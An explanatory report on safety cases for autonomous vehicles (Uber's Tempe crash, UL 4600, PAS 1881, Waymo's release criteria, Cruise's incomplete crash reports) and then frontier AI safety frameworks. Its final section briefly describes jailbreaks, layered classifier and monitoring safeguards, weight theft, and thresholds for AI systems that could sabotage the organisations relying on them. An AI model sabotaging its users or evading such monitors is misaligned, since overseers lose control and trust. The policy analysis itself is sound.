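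A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could have discovered that operators were not paying attention. Supervisors rarely checked the videos, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved. Operators also told the investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road away from designated crossings, as happened on the night of the crash.

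Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not, while its managers made the operator's job harder. A safety case would have had to include both decisions, because the claim that the car was safe to test depended on an attentive operator. Somebody could then have asked for evidence that one person, alone in a car that mostly drove itself, would stay attentive.

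The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. It also recommended that the federal road safety agency require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and evaluate the assessments. These assessments were voluntary at the time.

### How UL 4600 works

A month after the crash, Mike Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about self-driving vehicles at an event held by the standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a UL manager then began discussing a standard with him. UL published the result, UL 4600, on 1 April 2020. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, its lead technical contributor, described the work as "standardizing the safety case."

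The first edition runs to 281 pages. Each clause contains a requirement followed by a list of prompts, which are topics the safety case may need to address. Each prompt is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts include unusual situations, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or a black tyre tread lying on fresh black tarmac. A developer need not address prompts that do not apply to its vehicle. The standard does not prescribe any technology, so developers can choose their own sensors and software.

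UL 4600 does not specify how safe a vehicle must be. UL's *Intent and key principles* says the standard sets no performance criteria, no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. So one company could aim to match the death rate of human drivers, another could aim for a tenth of it, and both could conform. Neither has to publish its safety case, so the public might never learn that their targets differ.

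Under ANSI/UL 4600, experts from the development team examine the technical content, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor may be a company employee, although he encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Companies receive no certificate. This arrangement offers little protection against the weakness Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case, where even an outside reviewer failed to ask hard questions.

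Under the standard, developers go further than the Nimrod engineers did in checking assumptions against experience. They attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in real use, to the claims and assumptions in the case. For example, if a developer assumed that pedestrians cross a certain road only at crossings, the indicator would count the people who cross elsewhere. A few days of driving in Tempe might have disproved that assumption before anyone got hurt.

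But UL 4600 would not have applied directly to Uber's test car. The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and UL says it does not set benchmarks for road testing prototypes. A company whose finished vehicle conformed to UL 4600 would still need other rules for its safety drivers.

A developer can use its work under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case, though UL 4600 does not require conformance to either standard. Koopman calls UL 4600 an umbrella framework that helps ensure the other standards contribute to the safety of the whole system.

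Companies' own methods also influenced the standard. Uber released its *Safety Case Framework* into the public domain in July 2019, and Nat Beuse, its head of safety, said that the company had a lot to contribute when UL began its work. He was among the first members of the panel that approved UL 4600. The panel's 31 experts included people from other developers, insurers, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation. The standard remained voluntary in the United States, whereas the UN rules of 2026 require safety cases.

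UL issued the second edition of UL 4600 in March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added driverless trucks.

### Safety cases for trials, and two general methods

Britain had a specification for trials of self-driving vehicles before UL 4600 came out. In February 2020, BSI published PAS 1881, *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*, with government sponsorship and Fowler (2020) as technical author. It sets out what the organisation running a trial must put in its safety case. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can produce quickly to meet an urgent need, and it does not have the status of a British Standard.

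Several requirements correspond closely to the failures in Tempe. If the trial uses a safety driver, the safety case must explain how the organisation manages complacency, distraction and fatigue, and how it monitors the driver's performance. It must also contain evidence that the driver has enough time to notice a problem and respond. For a trial on a public road, the organisation must assess the route and draw up an emergency plan in consultation with the emergency services.

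PAS 1881 covers operational safety, meaning how the vehicle interacts with its route, its safety driver and other road users. It relies on separate assessments of functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity for the safety of the vehicle's own systems, and cites ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 as useful guidance. Its risk criterion is the traditional British "as low as reasonably practicable". Full compliance does not guarantee that a road authority or landowner will accept the safety case.

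SACE, the University of York's method for assuring autonomous systems, gives more help with the reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to describe each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. In the Tempe crash, for example, the scenario might be that the car is driving at 45 miles per hour, a person is walking across the road away from any marked crossing, and the software decides that she is stationary. This directs attention to decisions that can be dangerous even when every component works.

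The method also requires a detailed description of the surroundings. For an office robot, for example, the description must include what the doors are made of, because a lidar may not detect a translucent one. Engineers can never list every possible scenario on a street, so they have to argue that their list omits few dangerous ones. They can test this claim by comparing the list with what vehicles encounter in use.

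SACE covers only the work before deployment and leaves machine-learning components to a companion method, AMLAS. It relies on an external definition of "sufficiently safe". York first issued SACE in July 2022 and revised its verification stage in version 1.1, in July 2026.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is more general still, setting out the structure and contents of an assurance case for any system and any property, such as safety, security or reliability. By its definition, an assurance case must be auditable and include a claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, cite the 2011 edition to support the basic concepts of the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation.

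| Document | Subject | Risk criterion | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults | Absence of unreasonable risk | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as designed, and from foreseeable misuse | Absence of unreasonable risk | First full standard, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for vehicles without human supervision | Left to the developer | Third, 2023 |
| PAS 1881 | Safety case for trials | As low as reasonably practicable | Second, 2022 |
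| SACE | Method for building a safety case before deployment | Taken from elsewhere | Version 1.1, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | Structure of any assurance case | None | 2022 |

These documents are largely compatible in the form of a safety case. A company could write one case with the structure in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, build its arguments with SACE, check them against UL 4600 and reuse much of the evidence for a trial under PAS 1881. Their risk criteria differ much more. A British trial organiser has to show that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, while a developer that follows UL 4600 may choose a fixed death rate and need not reduce the risk below it.

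The number of documents is itself a problem, particularly for software companies new to safety engineering. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) found that standards for autonomous vehicles often duplicated one another and might be inconsistent, for example on risk management. It called for less duplication and an introductory guide for newcomers. SAE International, an engineering society that writes its own standards for automated driving, agreed with UL to apply parts of UL 4600 in those standards.

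### The ExamAI proposal

None of the safety case documents gave a manufacturer a presumption of conformity in Europe. The German research project ExamAI aimed to change this for factory robots and other autonomous machines. In their 2022 account of the project, Adler and Klaes proposed that the European system of harmonised standards should accommodate assurance cases. A standard would set requirements for developing, auditing and updating the case, and a manufacturer that met them would benefit from the presumption.

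They suggested a common outline for the argument. The maker would first show that conventional software could hardly do the machine-learning model's job. It would then limit the harm from the model's mistakes, for example by adding a separate check on whether the output is plausible. Finally, it would argue for each model that dangerous errors were both as rare as reasonably practicable and below a target rate. This combines the British criterion with a fixed number, so a maker that met the target could not stop there if further improvement was reasonably practicable.

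The experts at the project's workshop raised several difficulties besides the risk that auditors would reach different verdicts:

- **Trade secrets.** A complete case needs information from the supplier of each component, the maker of the machine and the company that uses it. Suppliers could write a separate module for each component and hide its inner workings. Adler and Klaes accept that this has limits, because outsiders cannot find flaws in an argument they are not allowed to read.
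- **Cost.** Working through a checklist requires less thought, so it can be faster and cheaper. Their reply is that an assurance case lets engineers concentrate on measures that actually improve safety.
- **Expertise.** Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Adler and Klaes want detailed guidance on what a good case looks like, which would also help auditors to agree.

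The last reply creates a difficulty, because guidance detailed enough for an inexperienced auditor to apply consistently would resemble the checklists that the proposal was meant to replace. Auditors also cannot solve the problem by calculating their confidence in an argument. Adler and Klaes cite a study of the available techniques that found "no plausible justification" for relying on them when deciding which critical systems to use.

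The project therefore recommended trying assurance cases in experimental areas first. It also asked for closer cooperation between AI researchers and safety engineers, and for public support to speed up standards work and help small companies and universities take part.

In 2022 European lawmakers and most standards committees were not moving towards assurance cases. The draft AI Act did not mention them, and the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, leaned towards fixed rules. Adler and Klaes found a role for assurance cases in only one international document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024 and which applies only to road vehicles.

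They also described a middle course, in which legislators would write the first few steps of the argument into law and make the resulting claims compulsory. Manufacturers could still choose their own evidence, but every auditor would judge the same claims.

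## Vehicle developers' own frameworks and their first audits, 2020–2025

The vehicle standards left developers to decide how safe their cars had to be and how to measure it. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described its approach in three papers, from 2020, 2023 and 2025. It wrote its own framework before fitting it to the outside standards.

### Waymo's methods in 2020

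By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, 74,000 of them without a human driver. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) divided its technology into three layers: hardware, the software that drives the car, and fleet operations.

Traditional engineering works well for the hardware. Engineers write a requirement and then test it. For example, a second computer must be able to stop the car if the main one fails. Driving software faces an endless variety of situations, so Waymo adds "simulated deployments", which estimate how the car would have performed with nobody at the wheel. In one version, engineers rerun recorded drives with the new software. In the other, the software drives a real car under supervision, and whenever the human operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise.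 Both versions rely on models of how other road users would have reacted, which Waymo acknowledged are uncertain.

Waymo had a programme to manage fatigue among its test operators. Engineers on call day and night could take some or all of the cars off the road. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolved the most serious issues.

Waymo learned from ISO 26262 but did not "rely strictly or exclusively" on it, partly because analysing parts one at a time can miss hazards that arise from their interactions. To find those hazards, it used STPA, a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases. It called its analyses consistent with the provisional ISO/PAS 21448 but not dependent on it.

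These were good reasons in 2020, when ISO/PAS 21448 still mainly covered driver assistance. However, an assessor can check whether a company conforms to a standard much more easily than whether it has learned from one.

### Turning the framework into a safety case

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, described their aim as "formally harmonizing our existing safety framework" with the best outside practice. They took their definition of a safety case from UL 4600 and their top-level goal, absence of unreasonable risk, from vehicle standards and American vehicle law.

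ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which gives an engineer nothing to measure. Waymo therefore starts by dividing the risk among three kinds of hazard:

- **Architectural hazards** come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placing of the sensors.
- **Behavioural hazards** come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
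- **In-service operational hazards** come from the rest of the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

For each kind, Waymo needs acceptance criteria, the term ISO 21448 uses for criteria that represent the absence of unreasonable risk. To check that the criteria for behavioural hazards leave no gaps, Favarò and colleagues classify each one in five ways:

- how severe the possible harm is;
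- whether the car starts a conflict with another road user or responds to one;
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions;
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault;
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests put a fully working car into conflicts that somebody else has started. They don't test conflicts the car starts itself or how a car behaves with a failed sensor, so other methods have to cover those. An overall crash rate is also not enough, because a fleet can have an excellent rate and still handle one type of junction badly.

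Waymo found no agreed way to establish that a safety case is credible, so it devised a "case credibility assessment". Working from the top down, it checks whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the goal. Working from the bottom up, it checks whether staff produced the evidence rigorously and whether that evidence covers the situations that matter. It also uses internal audits and other parts of its safety management system to check that people follow the processes the case describes.

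Waymo writes its safety case arguments in tables instead of Goal Structuring Notation. Besides the argument and the evidence, each table has a column for limitations and one for counter-arguments, where the writer must also explain why Waymo rejected them. Favarò and colleagues added these two columns in response to Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and they accept that this criticism may apply to their own format. The counter-arguments column is much like a list of defeaters, but a writer who has to explain every rejection may prefer counter-arguments that are easy to reject.

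The division of work gives some protection against this, although everyone involved was internal to the company. Safety experts who had not developed the framework wrote the case, the people responsible for each method corrected it, and another reviewer looked for bias.

Waymo also built the case from methods its staff already used, instead of writing an ideal argument and then looking for activities to match. This makes the case less likely to describe a system that does not exist, as the Nimrod case did. The drawback is that staff may overlook a hazard that none of the existing methods is designed to find. The five-way classification is meant to expose such gaps, but the 2023 paper develops it only for behavioural hazards.

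The assessment continues after release. During development, safety is supposed to emerge from sound engineering. The release review then relies on a prediction of how the cars will perform. Experience on the road tests that prediction and can raise or lower confidence in it, a stage Waymo calls "continuous confidence growth". The 2023 paper describes only the method and does not include the safety case itself.

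### How a release gets approved

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. Suppose its engineers have written software that can drive in denser fog than before. This changes the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, so the release needs a review. It would go through these steps:

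1. Each method has an owner, a specialist who recommends the target that the release should meet.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the recommendations into guidance, which the Safety Board approves or changes. This happens before the evaluation starts, so nobody can lower a target after seeing a disappointing result without reopening the decision.
3. The teams carry out the tests and analyses, and each owner writes a report on the release and presents it.
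4. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
5. The Safety Board decides whether to approve the release and under what limits.
6. The software goes to part of the fleet first, while staff compare its performance with the predictions.

For the fog software, the twelve criteria would raise questions such as these:

| Criterion | Question about the fog software |
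|---|---|
| System safety | Have engineers analysed the hazards that fog creates and reduced those above the risk target? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an attacker exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow? |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their tests, and how much risk does that leave? |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well does the car avoid crashes that others are about to cause, compared with a model of an attentive driver? |
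| Predicted collision risk | How many collisions per million miles should Waymo expect, at each level of severity, compared with human drivers? |
| Impeded progress | How often will the car slow down or stop improperly, or need rescuing? |
| Rules of the road | Does the car obey traffic law in fog? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? |
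| High severity | Have the tests covered the situations most likely to cause serious injury, and are engineers still finding new ones? |
| Conservative severity estimates | Has somebody assessed each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause? |
| Risk management | Have managers reviewed every remaining risk above "very low"? |
| Field safety | Can staff detect a new hazard on the road and suspend the service if necessary? |

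Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". In each simulated conflict, the software is rated better than, worse than or the same as the model, based on whether it crashes and how serious any injuries would be. Waymo then adds up the scores for groups of similar conflicts, and each group has its own pass mark. NIEON is a more demanding standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

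If the fog software avoids collisions well but strands vehicles too often, the Safety Board could delay the release until engineers fix the problem. It could also approve the software for lighter fog only, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive with it, or allow more of those miles in cities that seldom have fog. A cap limits how much harm a fault can do before somebody notices it, although it does not make any single mile safer.

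No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine risks from so many different sources into a single number, so the committee and the board must use judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

The paper also leaves out the targets. Under the high severity criterion, for example, engineers give priority to situations that exceed "X%" of their group. The paper argues that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. But Waymo already uses targets, and publishing them would have given regulators a starting point. Some of its other papers explain how it sets a few of them. For the rest, outsiders can see what Waymo assesses for a release but not the results it requires.

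Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains how this process relates to the safety case. The framework governs daily work and approvals, while the safety case documents the framework and assesses whether it works. The safety case's main argument is therefore about how Waymo judges releases. This is practical for a company that often updates its software, but it means that a sound safety case would not prevent a bad decision about a particular release.

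### What Waymo borrowed and what it changed

| Part of Waymo's approach | Taken from outside | Waymo's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level goal | Absence of unreasonable risk, from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and US law | Unpublished targets |
| Causes of hazards | Faults (ISO 26262), inadequate functions and misuse (ISO 21448), attacks (ISO/SAE 21434) | Hazards grouped into three layers |
| Acceptance criteria | The concept, from ISO 21448 | Five-way classification and twelve criteria |
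| Comparison with humans | Severity levels, from ISO 26262 | The NIEON model and adjusted crash rates |
| Safety case | The definition and the practice of stating limitations, from UL 4600 | Tables with counter-arguments |

Most of the borrowing concerns vocabulary and hazard analysis, but a few terms still differ. UL 4600 puts refuelling and maintenance under "non-operational safety", because the car is not driving at the time, whereas Waymo calls the hazards from these activities "in-service operational". An assessor who knew only one of the documents could look for a hazard in the wrong place. A table of equivalent terms would fix this, but setting the missing targets is a policy decision.

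### Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, took a different route. In 2021 it acquired Uber's self-driving division and with it the safety case framework that Uber had released after the Tempe crash. According to Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its five main claims are that the vehicle:

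- drives proficiently in normal operation;
- is fail-safe;
- copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events;
- undergoes continuous evaluation and improvement, along with the company's safety processes;
- comes from a trustworthy enterprise.

Aurora's framework also requires the company to work with industry groups on safety practices. Aurora's *Out on the road* (2021) lists committees at UL, SAE and other bodies in which the company took part. In it, the company doubted that one standard would ever cover every aspect of self-driving safety, and expected voluntary standards to shape later federal rules. A company that helps to write voluntary standards can contribute its experience, and may also steer them towards what it already does.

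Wagner and Carlan work at Edge Case Research, the company that reviewed Uber's framework and helped to produce UL 4600. Their own framework turns UL 4600 and other sources into argument templates for any developer. The top claim is that the autonomous driver is "safe enough" to operate in its operational design domain, and three branches support it:

- **"Live It Right"** argues that the organisation has a sound safety culture and management. It draws on the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for safety management systems.
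- **"Engineer It Right"** argues that the design is safe, using hazard analysis from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E as well as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.
- **"Operate It Right"** argues that precautions work in service and that the company acts on what it learns, using the safety performance indicators required by UL 4600.

The engineering branch uses fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of events lead to a hazard and how often each event should occur. The delivery robot's calculation could be drawn as a small tree, in which somebody steps into its path, the robot fails to stop and the collision causes a serious injury. An indicator would count how often people actually step into its path. If they did so twice in 10 deliveries instead of once, the estimated risk would double, and the company would have to reduce it or revise the safety case. Wagner and Carlan want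 software to make such comparisons automatically, but admit that this takes time and is difficult to set up.

One rule in the first branch forbids developers from setting low initial safety goals on the assumption that later updates will fix the bugs. Another forbids them from using the immaturity of machine-learning practice as an excuse to neglect established practice elsewhere in the vehicle. The framework also relies on independent assessments of whether the developer conforms to the relevant standards. A company that drew on ISO 26262 as selectively as Waymo did in 2020 would probably have to change the template or produce extra evidence.

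Wagner and Carlan show that the frameworks are largely compatible. Four of Aurora's claims correspond to their engineering and operating branches, and the claim about a trustworthy enterprise corresponds to their third branch, "Live It Right". They match Waymo's three layers only to the engineering and operating branches. Waymo covers the organisation through its safety management system and credibility assessment, which surround the argument rather than forming a branch of it.

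The templates make it easier to write a safety case, but each developer must still choose its own risk criterion. They also cover only the top nine levels, and Edge Case Research does not intend to publish its templates for the supporting documents. When Wagner and Carlan described the framework, it did not yet cover cybersecurity.

### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in unusual situations. Waymo said it was the first self-driving company to complete independent audits of both.

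Over several months, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for the safety case, including how staff create claims, find evidence and manage the whole process. They then checked whether staff applied the policies, partly through interviews. Interviews were sensible because they can reveal whether staff know about a safety case, and few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had one. For the remote assistance programme, the auditors also spent several days watching the work.

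Waymo reported that its safety case programme followed all the guidance in AVSC (2025) and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, the general standard for assurance cases. AVSC (2025) is a practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE International. It gives principles, criteria and examples for judging whether the arguments in a safety case are credible and well supported.

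Waymo had a say in that practice as a member of the consortium, alongside Aurora, Cruise and others (Blanco, 2025, in *Automotive Engineering*). Members must agree unanimously before the consortium publishes a practice, according to SAE Update (2024), so any of them can block a requirement. By contrast, a standards committee that works by consensus can overrule a single company once it has tried to resolve the objection. The consortium published the practice on 14 October 2025, weeks before Waymo announced the result, so the auditors may have begun work before the final text was available.

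TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The announcement does not say that TÜV SÜD also judged whether the claims were true, the targets strict enough or the cars safe. Neither ISO 15026-2 nor the description of the AVSC practice gives a level of acceptable risk that TÜV SÜD could have used for such a judgement. A company could therefore pass this kind of audit with a well-managed safety case even if its safety target were too lax.

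The public also knows the result only through Waymo. The company's announcement quotes a TÜV SÜD director but lists no individual findings, and TÜV SÜD does not appear to have published a report. Readers cannot tell how many claims the auditors sampled, whether they found weaknesses that Waymo then corrected, or what they would have counted as a failure. The audit was still more independent than UL 4600 requires, since that standard allows a company's own employee to act as assessor.

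A more thorough review would examine each claim separately. Automated driving engineers have started to develop methods for this. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), an SAE paper, proposes one for judging how well the evidence supports each claim. Publishing even a few such assessments would show outsiders how strict the assessor had been.

### What the crash rates add

Crash rates give more direct evidence about the cars. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a comparison covering about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Per million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).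 Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower for these crashes and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries.

The results behind the overall figure differ widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

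Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives more recent figures from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. According to the company, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer).

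Those two numbers imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 ÷ 0.95) and that Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo's underlying crash rate could easily be higher, with only three crashes happening by chance. But even if that rate were nearly nine over the same distance, about the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the reduction would still be around 85 per cent, assuming the estimate for human drivers is right.

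That estimate is the main source of doubt. Drivers do not report every minor crash, so Waymo adjusts the human figure by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. Some critics also object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A comparison with attentive people in new cars would better separate the effect of automated driving from that of emergency braking, although the existing one is closer to what a city wants to know when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic.

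Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need if no deaths occurred, but its software has changed many times over that distance. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

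The results strongly suggest that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate. They do not show how much the safety case contributed. A better test of the framework would compare the collision rate that Waymo predicted before each release with the rate that followed, but the 2025 paper gives no predicted rates. Phil Koopman, who led the technical work on UL 4600, warned that the overall figures on company dashboards can give too little weight to unusual failures and minor incidents.

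Other companies are harder to judge because they do not have to disclose how many driverless miles they drive. A federal order requires them to report crashes, but any physical contact counts as one. The IIHS researchers estimated that people would have reported only 22 per cent of 736 such crashes to the police. The researchers had to review the reports themselves to make the comparison. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

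### Cruise and the missing part of a crash report

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had also described a safety management system in a public safety report in 2022. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then carried out its usual manoeuvre of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

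The Cruise car created a new hazard by pulling over after the crash, a procedure that is meant to reduce risk and normally does. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change the software.

The company's conduct afterwards did it more damage. The next day its staff played officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud, and internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information.

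Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety agency $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

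Cruise's staff found the hazard within hours, as a safety management system is meant to ensure, but failed when they had to tell people outside the company about it. None of Waymo's twelve release criteria covers candour towards regulators. Aurora's claim of a trustworthy enterprise could include it, but someone would have to decide what evidence would support that claim.

Wichner, Wishart and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry*, found a similar gap in the outside guidance. Most of the frameworks they compared had no systematic way to manage safety culture. The AVSC's document on safety management systems mentioned it briefly, as an outcome, and the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation did not mention it. The nuclear and chemical industries had gone further by defining the attributes of a healthy safety culture. Wichner,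 who works at Waymo, and his colleagues proposed a single framework for the self-driving industry, drawing on these other fields.

They also warned against asking companies to follow several frameworks at once. Their example was American transit agencies that run both underground and commuter trains, which have to meet two sets of federal requirements for safety management. They suspected that the inconsistent terms and rules make it harder to run an effective safety management system, but they did not test this.

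Better culture would also make the crash statistics more reliable, because the IIHS researchers had to start from reports that companies file themselves. Cruise's first reports to the federal agency recorded the collision but left out the dragging, so a researcher who relied on them would have counted the crash but missed the part that Cruise's software caused.

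## Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks since 2023

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

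OpenAI issued its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed on 17 May 2024 and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

The AI companies were writing rules for abilities that no model had yet shown, whereas Waymo could draw on years of driving. The AI companies therefore had to guess which tests would detect those abilities and which safeguards would be enough. Partly for this reason, they have revised the rules often. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026.

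### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, voluntary promises by AI companies (UK government, 2024). Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed at first, according to Longterm Wiki, and others joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below a threshold. The companies chose their own risks and thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

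In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve published frameworks, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### From a severe risk to a release decision

A developer starts by choosing which risks are severe enough to need thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. It has none specifically for cyberattacks, so a model with dangerous hacking skills could reach a threshold in OpenAI's framework but not in Anthropic's.

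The developer then sets a capability threshold for each risk, usually in words, because nobody knows in advance which test score would indicate real danger. For biological weapons, testers might give the model virology problems, or compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without its help.

A dangerous model can look harmless if testers make too little effort to draw out its abilities. On the web page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The first version of the policy had also called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The buffer was meant to give warning well before a model gained a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it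 could not predict abilities that precisely.

Tests seldom settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so it matters whether a company must show that the model has reached it or that it has not. The 2024 version of Anthropic's framework required the company to show that a model was still far enough from each threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. A company can therefore treat a threshold as reached when it can no longer show that the model falls short of it.

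Reaching the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguard. One prevents users from misusing the model, and the other prevents theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy with no restrictions. For biological weapons, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who may use the model with fewer restrictions;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check requests and answers as they pass;
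- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

Anthropic also set a goal of building an internal method that would find as many jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. This goal is more demanding than having safeguards of a certain type, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

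The company then decides whether the model may go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff may review the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve any decision that relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, meaning that the model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

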